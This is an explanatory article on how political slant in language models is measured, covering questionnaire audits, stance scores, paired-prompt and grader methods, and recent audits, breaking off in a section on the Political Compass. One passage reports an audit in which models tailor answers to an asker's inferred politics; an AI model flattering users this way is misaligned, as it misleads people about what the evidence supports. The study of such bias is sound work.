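# Political slant in language models: how it is measured, how prompts draw out far-left positions, and what is known of its causes

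## What political slant in a language model means

Political slant in a large language model is the tendency of its answers to favour one side of politics. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on such models. People have argued about their slant almost since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By January 2023, researchers in Munich and Hamburg had posted a paper that said ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", as the think tank Brookings reported that year. Later audits have mostly found a left lean too, and governments have begun to demand neutral AI.

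Much of the public argument about political slant in language models relies on screenshots of chatbot replies. A chatbot asked whether private investors should own large companies might reply that workers should take them over and that capitalism has to go. People then share the screenshot on social media as proof that the model is Marxist. Real cases are often milder than this. In January 2026, according to The Daily Beast, the conservative commentator Katie Miller called ChatGPT "dangerously woke" after another user posted its account of a fatal shooting by a US immigration agent. The account faulted the agents' conduct.

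A model's *default slant* is the direction its answers lean when the prompt gives no political cue. An *elicited position* is one that something in the prompt led the model to express. The *cause* of either is whatever in the making of the model produced it. Even if the imaginary screenshot about companies showed a real chatbot's answer, it wouldn't be enough to establish the model's default slant, whether the answer was an elicited position, or the cause of either.

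A model's default slant can differ greatly from the position a prompt draws out. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how far the answers of six models lay from those of Democratic voters on 30 questions, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions of answers. Presenting the asker as a student made almost no difference, and presenting them as a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the answers about 0.03 further from the Democrats' answers. A conservative cue moved them 0.47 further, roughly thirteen times the largest non-partisan shift. A screenshot that leaves out one sentence of the asker's self-description could therefore hide the cause of a shift that large.

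In the same study, researchers gave the models no cue and had them guess which answer the asker would prefer. The models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time, so a default answer may already be tailored to an imagined reader. Default answers are still worth measuring because they are what people get when they just ask.

### From web text to assistant

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

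The probabilities come first from *pretraining*, the earliest and largest training stage. Developers run the model over a huge corpus, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Nobody at this stage marks an answer on company ownership as good or bad. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as predicting "the next token on a webpage from the internet" and point out that this differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

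The result is a *base model*, which responds oddly in conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes prompting a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then rambled on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training, gave only the name and the dates of both terms.

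A base model given the question "Should private investors own large companies?" might continue with four more exam questions, a forum quarrel, or the opening of an economics lecture. An attack on private ownership becomes likely if the question appears under the masthead of a communist newspaper, and a defence becomes likely if it appears under a chamber of commerce's letterhead. It makes little sense to ask for a single position on ownership from the base model, because its position depends heavily on what sort of author the preceding text suggests.

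Researchers call that author a *persona*. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Working out who is speaking makes the next word easier to predict, so many researchers suspect that pretraining teaches models to imitate personas.

*Fine-tuning*, meaning all later training, turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly starts with example answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good behaviour, and Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text is now a question followed by a good reply, and Lambert explains that developers usually score its predictions only on the reply. If a contractor answers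 the ownership question with the case for each side, the model becomes more likely to write answers like that, and the same happens if the contractor writes a brisk defence of nationalisation. Habits learned from these examples can also carry over to questions that aren't in the set, even questions of a different kind. InstructGPT, for example, learned to follow some instructions in languages that hardly appeared in its fine-tuning data.

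Then comes *preference training*, in which people or another model judge which of two answers is better. OpenAI's contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. From these pairs the developers train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives any answer a single score, r. The usual rule connecting scores to choices is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

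where only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance that a rater prefers A. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three means 95%. The developers then have the assistant write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In InstructGPT a penalty kept it from drifting too far from where it stood before.

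Suppose raters see three answers about company ownership: one sets out both sides, one calls for expropriation, and one defends private investors. If most raters rank the two-sided answer first, the assistant learns to write two-sided answers. But the raters also have to rank the other two, and if they slightly but consistently prefer the call for expropriation, the scores will also reflect that preference, whether or not anyone noticed or wanted it.

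Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Even within that group, two raters agreed only about 73% of the time.

The last influence, the *system prompt*, involves no training. It is a set of standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's message, normally out of the user's sight. Lambert's example tells the chatbot to talk like a pirate. A trade union could tell the chatbot on its website to present the union's policies, and the chatbot's answer on company ownership would change the same day. A screenshot of the chat would not show the instruction.

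Researchers disagree about how much each stage of training contributes to the finished assistant. Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, as summarised in *Story Imprinting* (2026), that pretraining gives the model a large cast of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this account. It extracted directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to character traits from early in pretraining, and found that pushing the finished assistant along the same directions still changed its behaviour. The experiments in *Story Imprinting* fit the account less well. Models fine-tuned on stories about human characters picked up the characters' arbitrary habits, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. The model is unlikely to have learned a character with that habit from web text,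 so later training seems able to add traits as well as select them.

A left-leaning answer about ownership could therefore come from the writers in the corpus, the contractors, the raters, the operator, or some mixture, and readers could not tell which from the text alone.

### Left, right and far-left

Most tests of political slant in language models use two axes. On the economic axis, the left favours redistribution, regulation and more public ownership, and the right favours private ownership, lower taxes and freer markets. The social axis covers issues such as abortion, policing, immigration and religion, with liberal or libertarian positions at one end and conservative or authoritarian ones at the other. Researchers often test models with the Political Compass, a website dating from 2000 that places people on two such axes by their responses to 62 propositions.

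A party can combine left-wing economics with conservative social policy, as the Lithuanian Farmers and Greens Union does. A model could likewise lean left on abortion and be centrist on taxes, and the label "left-leaning" alone would hide that difference.

"Far-left" covers positions beyond the ordinary left and social democracy, such as communism, revolutionary socialism, anarchism and related views. Their supporters disagree about a great deal, including whether to use the state or abolish it, but most want to replace capitalism and reach a classless society. On our question, a social democrat would typically let investors keep most companies, tax and regulate them, and perhaps put some utilities in public hands. The far-left answer is to end private ownership of large companies.

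People often confuse a mild left-wing slant with a far-left one. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested the major chatbots for The Washington Post and found that their default answers included support for taxing the wealthy and for single-payer health care, in which one public insurer covers everyone. Those positions are left-wing in the United States but not far-left, and a mild default slant is not evidence that a model is communist by default.

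A score of "two points left of centre" means little unless the country and period are specified, because the political centre differs between countries and moves over time. Single-payer health care is a left-wing position in the United States, but conservative provincial governments run it in Canada. In the 1790s, a Frenchman on the left was a republican, but being a republican in France no longer indicates a position on the left or right. American state governments moved towards economic intervention between 1936 and 1970 and have roughly stayed there, while their social policies have grown more liberal since 1970.

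*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines neutrality by people's approval instead of by a fixed centre. An answer is neutral when it gets as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping their approval balanced. This definition works in any country and doesn't assume a single left–right line, but somebody still has to choose the groups.

Asking the model where the centre is doesn't help much either. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models told to answer as a centrist gave nearly the same answers as they gave by default. Their defaults may be centrist, or they may place the centre wherever their defaults are, and the similarity doesn't show which.

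### Errors, refusals and beliefs

Slant is different from factual error. If a chatbot misstates how much a wealth tax raised, that is a factual error whichever side it favors, though repeated errors that favor the same side are evidence of slant. An answer can be slanted even if every sentence is accurate, for example when it gives four arguments for public ownership and one against. In the case that angered Miller, much of the dispute was over what the agents did, for which the relevant evidence is video and testimony rather than a political test.

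It is hard to infer a political slant from a single refusal. In early 2023 Twitter users shared a case in which ChatGPT wrote a poem about Joe Biden but declined to write one about Donald Trump, and Brookings confirmed it that April. The difference between the two responses suggests a slant, whereas a chatbot that declined both requests would merely be cautious. Some patterns of refusal matter politically but don't fit on the left–right axis. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), major models are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world.

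Slant can be measured without settling whether a language model has beliefs, because slant is a property of the model's answers. In May 2026 Futurism quoted an AI agent, a model working through tasks on its own, as writing, "Without collective voice, 'merit' becomes whatever management says it is". The same article warned that such models have no beliefs in the normal sense, though the sentence sounds like conviction. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they measured honesty. They could not infer a model's beliefs from the "big black box", so they checked whether its statements were true. Similarly, if a model argues for public ownership with one user and against it with the next, anyone can count the two answers, whether or not the model believes either.

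### Why one answer cannot stand for a model

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model answers the ownership question with a call for expropriation once in a hundred tries. A user who asks once will probably not see that answer. If a thousand people ask, about ten will see it, and the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The people who get a dull paragraph on the pros and cons have no reason to post it. The answers that reach social media are therefore mostly rare ones, and some would be startling even if the model's typical answer were perfectly balanced.

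A person can also miss a slant by checking too few answers. If three answers in ten are one-sided, someone who checks one answer has a 70% chance of finding none that are one-sided, and someone who checks two has a 49% chance.

In the Washington Post test that Schaul reported, Google could not reproduce one-sided answers from its own model. This can happen without either the newspaper or the company making a mistake, because a program that draws its answers at random can give one person a one-sided reply and another person a different reply to the same prompt. Only repeated sampling will show how common the one-sided reply is.

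## How to measure a model's default slant

To measure a model's default slant, a researcher has to choose the questions, the format of the answers, how many times to ask, how to score the answers, and what to count as neutral. For example, a researcher studying a model's views on private ownership of large companies could ask about it directly, or have the model agree or disagree with a statement about nationalising railways. The researcher could require a one-word answer or allow an essay, ask once or two thousand times, and count agreements or have people rate the text. They could then compare the result with party programmes or opinion polls, or report it without a comparison. Researchers have made these choices very differently, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

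### The questionnaires of 2023

Early tests of ChatGPT used questionnaires meant for people. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) tested it with two voting advice applications, websites that show voters which party they agree with most. ChatGPT had to answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to 38 statements from the German Wahl-O-Mat and 30 from the Dutch StemWijzer. The study also included the 62 propositions of the Political Compass. The paper reports a total of 630 statements, which matches the 130 distinct statements plus five further runs of the German list and the Compass.

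ChatGPT's answers scored 72.4% agreement with the German Greens, 55.3% with the Conservatives and 38.2% with the Nationalists. The Greens stayed first, or tied for first, when researchers negated the statements, reversed their order, made them more formal or translated them. But repeating the same prompts cut the Greens' lead over the Conservatives from 17 points to 9, so the size of the lean was much less stable than its direction.

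Hartmann and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with German voters. They divided each party's agreement score by the total for all six parties and treated the result as the chance that ChatGPT would vote for that party. By this measure ChatGPT favoured the Socialists by 13.7 percentage points more than the electorate did, but most of that gap comes from the way agreement scores were converted into votes. A model that agreed equally with all six parties would give each of them 16.7%. The Socialists won only about 5% of the vote among these parties, so even that model would seem to favour them by 11 points more than voters did. The agreement scores are better evidence of a lean than the comparison with the election.

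The Political Compass became the most common test. It has 14 propositions on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, seven on country and world, six on sex and five on religion. A typical one is "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and a weighted sum of the choices gives the respondent's position on each axis.

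In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) put the 62 propositions to ChatGPT 100 times in shuffled order. They then had it answer as an average Democrat and as an average Republican, and compared each set of answers with its default answers. The correlation was 0.96 for the Democrat and −0.12 for the Republican, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. On 62 politically neutral questions, the default answers closely matched both impersonations, so the party labels alone didn't produce the gap. Repeating the questions was useful because the default answers to one proposition ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

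The weakness of this design is that it compares the model's default answers with the model's own portrayals of partisans. If its Republican is a caricature, a default answer can differ from the caricature without differing much from real Republicans' answers. Correlation is also a poor measure of how extreme the answers are. ChatGPT's default answers correlated at 0.94 with those it gave as a "radical" Democrat, nearly as strongly as with those it gave as an average one, so the two correlations can't show whether the model was mildly or radically left.

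Other critics doubted that ChatGPT had opinions to measure. In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on most of the same propositions. Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT's Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated* quotes Narayanan's further objections that Motoki and colleagues had tested an older model, that their prompt bypassed its refusals, and that reversing the order of items in the prompt could turn a Democratic lean into a Republican one.

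### Forced answers and free ones

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass test. In 10 of them, the prompts pushed the model to pick one of the four options. They then offered ten models the same options without insisting on a choice. Four of the models never picked one, and the model that picked most often did so 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and six were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore rules out two-sided answers, which many people would call neutral.

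Small changes in wording also affected the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when the researchers asked how it "perceives" each proposition, and −3.2 and −4.4 when they told it to "state" its opinion. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's own chart for 2020. However, GPT-3.5 and the other model in this experiment, a small one from the French company Mistral, stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

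Röttger and colleagues then had both models write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts, still with an instruction to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and the Mistral model on 23. Neither switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any. The models seem to tend to agree in the multiple-choice format, to disagree in essays, or both. Of the switches that affected the economic axis, at least two thirds were to the right, so these models looked more left-wing on economics in the questionnaire than in their essays.

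The Compass still has defenders. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it because a fixed set of questions makes large comparisons manageable, and limits its claims to positions on that test. It relies on *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), which gave 24 chat models 11 different orientation tests, because anyone can fault a single test, and found a slant in the same direction across tests. Maxim Lott, whose site Tracking AI quizzes chatbots daily, adds that the questions haven't changed for decades, which makes it easy to follow a model over time. These are decent reasons to trust the Compass for direction and trend, but they don't answer the objection from Röttger and colleagues, because questionnaires that share a format would also share any distortion it causes.

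### Many wordings and a stance score

If a model's answers change with wording and chance, one remedy is to vary the wording and ask each question many times. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) did this with 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. Unlike those in the Compass, these statements concern concrete policies, and political parties have published their answers to them.

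Each statement came in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation, and an opposite that avoids the word "not". For "The state should own the railways", the negation would be "The state should not own the railways" and the opposite might be "The state should give up the railways". The researchers combined each version with 12 instructions, which asked for a verdict in six ways, each with the two answer options in either order. They ran every combination 30 times, which makes 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement and over half a million for one model.

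The paraphrases show whether the model reacts to particular words, and the reversed statements show whether it agrees with everything. The swapped options show whether it favours whichever option comes first, and the 30 repeats show how much the answers vary by chance. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not replace the repeats because, according to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, it can hide the spread of answers and make the result more sensitive to the prompt.

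Ceron and colleagues also gave six students 50 of the statements, in several versions. Across paraphrases, the largest model, Llama 2 70B, was about as consistent as the students, with an agreement score of 0.89 against their 0.90. On negated statements, a perfectly consistent respondent would score −1. The students scored −0.69 and the model −0.36, which means both sometimes contradicted themselves, but the model did so far more.

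The 2024 study measured political lean only on statements where a model passed every test. This removes noise, but it also removes the issues on which the model has no steady position. Readers therefore need to know how many statements remained, so they can tell a model that leans on every statement from one that leans strongly on a tenth of them and has no stable answer to the rest.

A *stance score* sums up such answers for one policy. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, calculate it as

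stance = (1/n) × Σ (a × r)

where n is the number of statements that bear on the policy and that the model answered. For each statement, a is +1 if agreeing supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it, and r is the model's response, from −1 for constant disagreement to 1 for constant agreement. If a model agrees 90% of the time and disagrees 10% of the time, a simple way to set r is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

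Suppose the policy is public ownership, and three imaginary models respond to five statements as follows.

| Statement | a | r, left-leaning model | r, model that always says yes | r, divided model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state should own the railways | +1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| The state should own the power grid | +1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| The state should take over the largest banks | +1 | 0.4 | 1 | −1 |
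| Private investors should be free to own hospitals | −1 | −0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| The state should sell its shares in the post office | −1 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Stance score** | | **0.60** | **0.20** | **0** |

For the left-leaning model, the products of a and r are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. They add up to 3, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.60. For the model that always says yes, the products add up to 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, so its score is 0.20. It looks mildly left-wing only because three of the five statements favour public ownership.

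Reversed wordings reduce this error but do not remove it. In the six-version design, four versions keep the original meaning and two reverse it. A model that always says yes is therefore counted as agreeing four times and disagreeing twice, so r falls from 1 to one third and the score falls from 0.20 to about 0.07. The score would be zero if half the versions were reversed, or if equal numbers of statements favoured each side. Ceron and colleagues encountered the same problem in 2024 when comparing models with real parties. Left-wing and centrist parties agreed with the statements more often than right-wing ones, so a simulated model that always agreed looked closer to the left. The researchers therefore examined the models' agreements and disagreements separately, and found the left lean in both.

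The divided model has definite views: it supports nationalising the railways but not the banks. Yet it scores zero, the same as a model that answers at random. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that averaging across issues can make strong positions on opposite sides look like moderation. Scoring each policy separately helps to reveal these positions. The larger models in the 2024 study supported environmental protection and the welfare state, but also law and order, a mix that a single left–right score would have obscured.

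A stance score measures how consistently a model takes a side, not how radical its positions are. For example, one of the European statements calls for free childcare at least three days a week. A social democrat and a communist could both agree with it every time and score 1. To detect a far-left default, a tester needs statements that divide the far left from the ordinary left, such as a call to end all private ownership of large companies.

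The prompt's language is another thing to vary, because a score based only on English prompts may not hold in other languages. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) questioned nine models on 24 mostly international issues. When the countries in a dispute spoke different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

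### Paired prompts, essays, raters and graders

Even 2,160 answers per statement show only whether the model agrees or disagrees, which users seldom ask a chatbot. Paired prompts are closer to ordinary use. The tester makes two requests that differ only in political side, such as a persuasive essay for public ownership and one against it, and compares the replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a set of 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. A grader checks whether the two replies have similar depth and evidence, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the model refused either request.

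Comparing a model's responses to paired requests, one for each side, is good at catching unequal effort, such as three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. It can miss a slant in what the model says when the prompt doesn't specify a side. For example, a model could write equally good essays for and against public ownership, but still argue for nationalisation when asked a neutral question about ownership. Two equally poor essays would also count as even treatment. If the evidence is stronger on one side, a model that reports it accurately may produce an unequal pair.

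OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses sets of five questions instead of pairs. Each set covers one topic and runs from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, which shows whether the replies become more slanted as the questions do. The grader checks for political opinions presented as the model's own, one-sided coverage, language that inflames or dismisses the user's view, and unjustified refusals. Even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers did not score zero, so a low score above zero means little unless it is compared with theirs.

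Free writing tasks can show which facts a model puts first, which objections it omits and whose vocabulary it adopts, all of which a verdict leaves out. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) has models write at most 50 words on an issue without asking for their opinion, which reduces refusals. The results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues had ChatGPT generate text and images, and the size and direction of the skew varied with the theme. If a model's overall lean changes when a tester drops a few topics, the average mostly reflects the topic list.

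Testers need to handle refusals carefully in any of these tests. For one set of prompts, *Framing the Narrative* allows up to six attempts before recording a non-answer. A model that refuses 80% of the time would still have a 74% chance of answering at least once in six tries (1 − 0.8^6). Retrying would then make a model that usually declines look as if it has a position, unless the tester also reports how often the model refused at first, as that study does. Lott's tracker repeats a refused question ten times and, if every attempt fails, scores the model on its most recent answer from an earlier day.

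People can rate the answers instead. In the study by Stray and colleagues, more than 7,400 Americans gave their own position on an issue and then rated an answer without knowing which model had produced it. These ratings can show that people on one side find the answers worse, even when no automatic rule would have flagged them. But raters can't easily penalise the omission of a fact they have never heard of, and they may mark an answer down for disagreeing with them. On abortion, conservatives gave a balanced answer 26% less approval than an answer that argued their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". The ratings for approval, fairness and bias also rose and fell together, so a low score for fairness may reflect little more than dislike. Stray and colleagues mention an earlier study by Westwood and others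 that asked people which party an answer favoured. A refusal favours neither party, so it could pass that test even if nobody found it useful.

Most testers now use another model to score the thousands of answers they collect. This works well when the task is simple. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether an essay agreed with a proposition, it matched human labels at least 99% of the time. Alali and colleagues checked 60 of their automatic labels by hand and found 58 correct, though with so small a sample the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 99%.

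Even-handedness is harder to judge. In Anthropic's test, Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs as graders, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but two models with the same blind spot would also agree. The two models also applied different standards despite having the same instructions. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only said the issue was complex and never did the task, while Claude failed such pairs. As a result, their scores for Llama 4, one of the tested models, differed noticeably.

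*Framing the Narrative* guards against any one grader's quirks by taking the median of three models' scores and hiding which model wrote the answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, has a grader from a different developer score everything again, and hides the countries' names in some of the answers. If scores change when the names are hidden, the grader was reacting to the names. The same check would work with political parties.

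### Where neutral lies

All these methods can show that one model leans further left than another, or that a model treats two sides differently. A tester who says that a model leans left of *neutral* also has to define neutral, and there is no agreed definition. Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has argued that either the zero point of a political test or the spread of public opinion is neutral. The Compass's centre depends on how its designers weighted the answers.

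Comparing a model with survey respondents gives a more concrete measure. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) had ChatGPT place itself on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), then answer 16 questions on political economy. The study compared its answers with those of people in a large European survey who had placed themselves on the same scale. Respondents whose answers matched ChatGPT's had placed themselves further left than ChatGPT had. The finding is useful for judging how the model describes itself, but the method treats the middle of European opinion as the centre.

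Company tests mostly use equal treatment as the standard. This avoids having to define a political centre, but testers must still decide which questions have two sides. A commentary on OpenAI's test, published by NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado, objects that nobody needs both sides of flat-earth theory. Most people would accept that, but they disagree about which political questions are equally settled.

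The same answer can also be neutral by one standard and slanted by another. In a hypothetical country with two parties, one wants no tax on flights and the other wants €40 a ticket. The median voter, the one with half the electorate on either side, would accept €10. Economists broadly agree that each flight does €30 of damage to the climate. A chatbot, asked what the tax should be, replies that €20 seems fair. That answer is neutral relative to the midpoint between the parties. It leans towards the party that wants the tax relative to the median voter, and towards the party that doesn't relative to the economists' figure. By the standard of equal treatment, the chatbot should have given the case for each side without naming a figure.

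None of the four standards is obviously right. The economists can estimate the damage, but whether passengers should pay for it is a question of values, and the median voter may be badly informed about the damage. A party can also shift the midpoint just by demanding more. A tester can keep anyone from picking a standard to suit the verdict by fixing it before seeing any answers, much as Hartmann and colleagues registered their plans before running their experiments.

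## What recent audits found and why they disagree

In June 2026 The Washington Post reported that most leading chatbots lean left. On 22 October a Swedish university announced that five of six models stay near the political middle. Two days later TechCrunch reported that, when told to name a candidate, one model nearly always picked Democrats and another nearly always picked Republicans. All three reports can be accurate, because the testers set different tasks, mostly used different versions of the models, and disagreed about what counts as slant.

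### What readers saw and what the text contained

The largest of the recent audits had ordinary Americans judge the partisan slant of models' answers. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Participants compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which models had written them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each.

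Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers saw nearly all the answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. They saw one widely used model's answers as left-leaning on 24 questions. Readers perceived about four times as much left lean in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and the second most in those of Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Google's and DeepSeek's average ratings did not differ significantly from neutral. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, so conservative readers' dislike of the answers can't explain the whole result.

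One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Readers judged that answer left-leaning. When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Readers found the neutral answers less slanted and better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Those answers also contained more words like "complex" and "balance", so some of the improvement may come from a more careful tone.

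Hall concedes that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a correct one can seem slanted. The team limited this problem by choosing questions that depend mostly on values. They also found that language models are poor at predicting whether a person would see a slant in another model's answer, which is a problem for the many audits that use a model as the grader.

A few months before, David Rozado had measured the text itself. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined four methods in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank:

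- He drew up 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "southern border". He then compared how often the models used each kind.
- He had GPT-4o mini label the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- The same model scored the sentiment of texts about 290 public figures, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive.
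- He gave each model three political orientation tests, ten times each.

Chat models leaned left on average by all four methods. Rozado checked the phrase count on a million articles from 48 news outlets, where it correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' slant. But he notes that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English. If so, even a neutral text would score as somewhat Democratic.

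Rozado combined the methods by standardising each set of scores and then averaging them. Standardising subtracts the average for all the models tested from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. This puts a phrase count and a quiz result on the same scale, but it also sets zero at the models' average. The combined score can therefore be used to rank the models, but not to measure how far any of them is from neutral.

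Rozado ranked 20 chat models from least to most slanted. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b came first, xAI's Grok second, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash last. Westwood and his colleagues found Google to be the least slanted company and xAI the second most slanted. The two audits agree on the direction of the lean but disagree about which companies' models lean most. Since Google's models were at both ends of Rozado's list, a company's average may depend heavily on which of its models the tester includes. Rozado also warns that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

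### The Washington Post test and the replies to it

For the Washington Post, Schaul asked six models 30 questions each, with no personalisation, and told them to answer in 30 words. A reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one, or both. The percentages come from *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026), and the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Arya is a chatbot from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises its "conservative principles". The last column is the first percentage minus the second.

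| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides | Net left lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 |

With 30 questions, Gemini's 7% is two answers. Grok's 40% and 33% are 12 and 10 answers, a difference too small to establish a lean.

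Schorr calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, which matches the last column. Grok's left-wing and right-wing answers nearly cancelled out, but it gave both sides less often than Claude or even Arya did. A user who asked it a single question would usually have heard only one side. On transgender rights, for example, Grok argued only the right-wing position.

Critics objected that thirty words left little room for an argument, a counterargument and a reason for each. One critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with all of the Post's instructions, then without the word limit, and then without any of the instructions. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell from 80% to 62% and then to 34% for GPT-5.5, and from 38% to 17% and then to 9% for Claude.

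Answer length mattered, but for GPT-5.5 the rest of the instructions mattered more. Those instructions were to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person and leave "the essay" without a title. The critic suspects that the word "essay" was responsible, because people often write essays to argue for one side, but the experiments on single sentences were too small to settle this.

The critic also objected to some of the questions. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, an idea that most Republicans reject too. Another was whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", which describes one side more favourably. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One-sided left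 answers then fell to 16% for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Claude.

This last step is more debatable than the others because it changes the subject matter instead of the format. Still, it's hard to see why a chatbot should lose points for opposing wars of conquest. The Decoder similarly objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding them from a chatbot would mean treating facts or basic rights as optional.

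Part of the Post's finding holds up. The critic had two newer models regrade the full-length answers to the remaining questions for overall lean, considering their evidence, emphasis and conclusions. They rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, but only about 11% solidly left. They rated 16% of Claude's answers centre-left and none further left. The graders came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they were grading, but the critic also checked samples by hand. The short format seems to have produced most of GPT-5.5's one-sided answers, but a milder lean remained in its full-length answers.

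A defender of the Post could reply that the word limit revealed a real preference that long two-sided answers can hide. That preference matters a lot to someone who wants a quick verdict, but much less to someone who reads four paragraphs on each side.

### Sixteen models on the Political Compass

A month after the Post's report, a claim spread that nearly all leading models are left-libertarian. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, traces it to a blog post by Unslop.run, a small lab that builds tools for detecting AI-written text. Its writer, who goes by Viktor, warned that the test was not fully rigorous.

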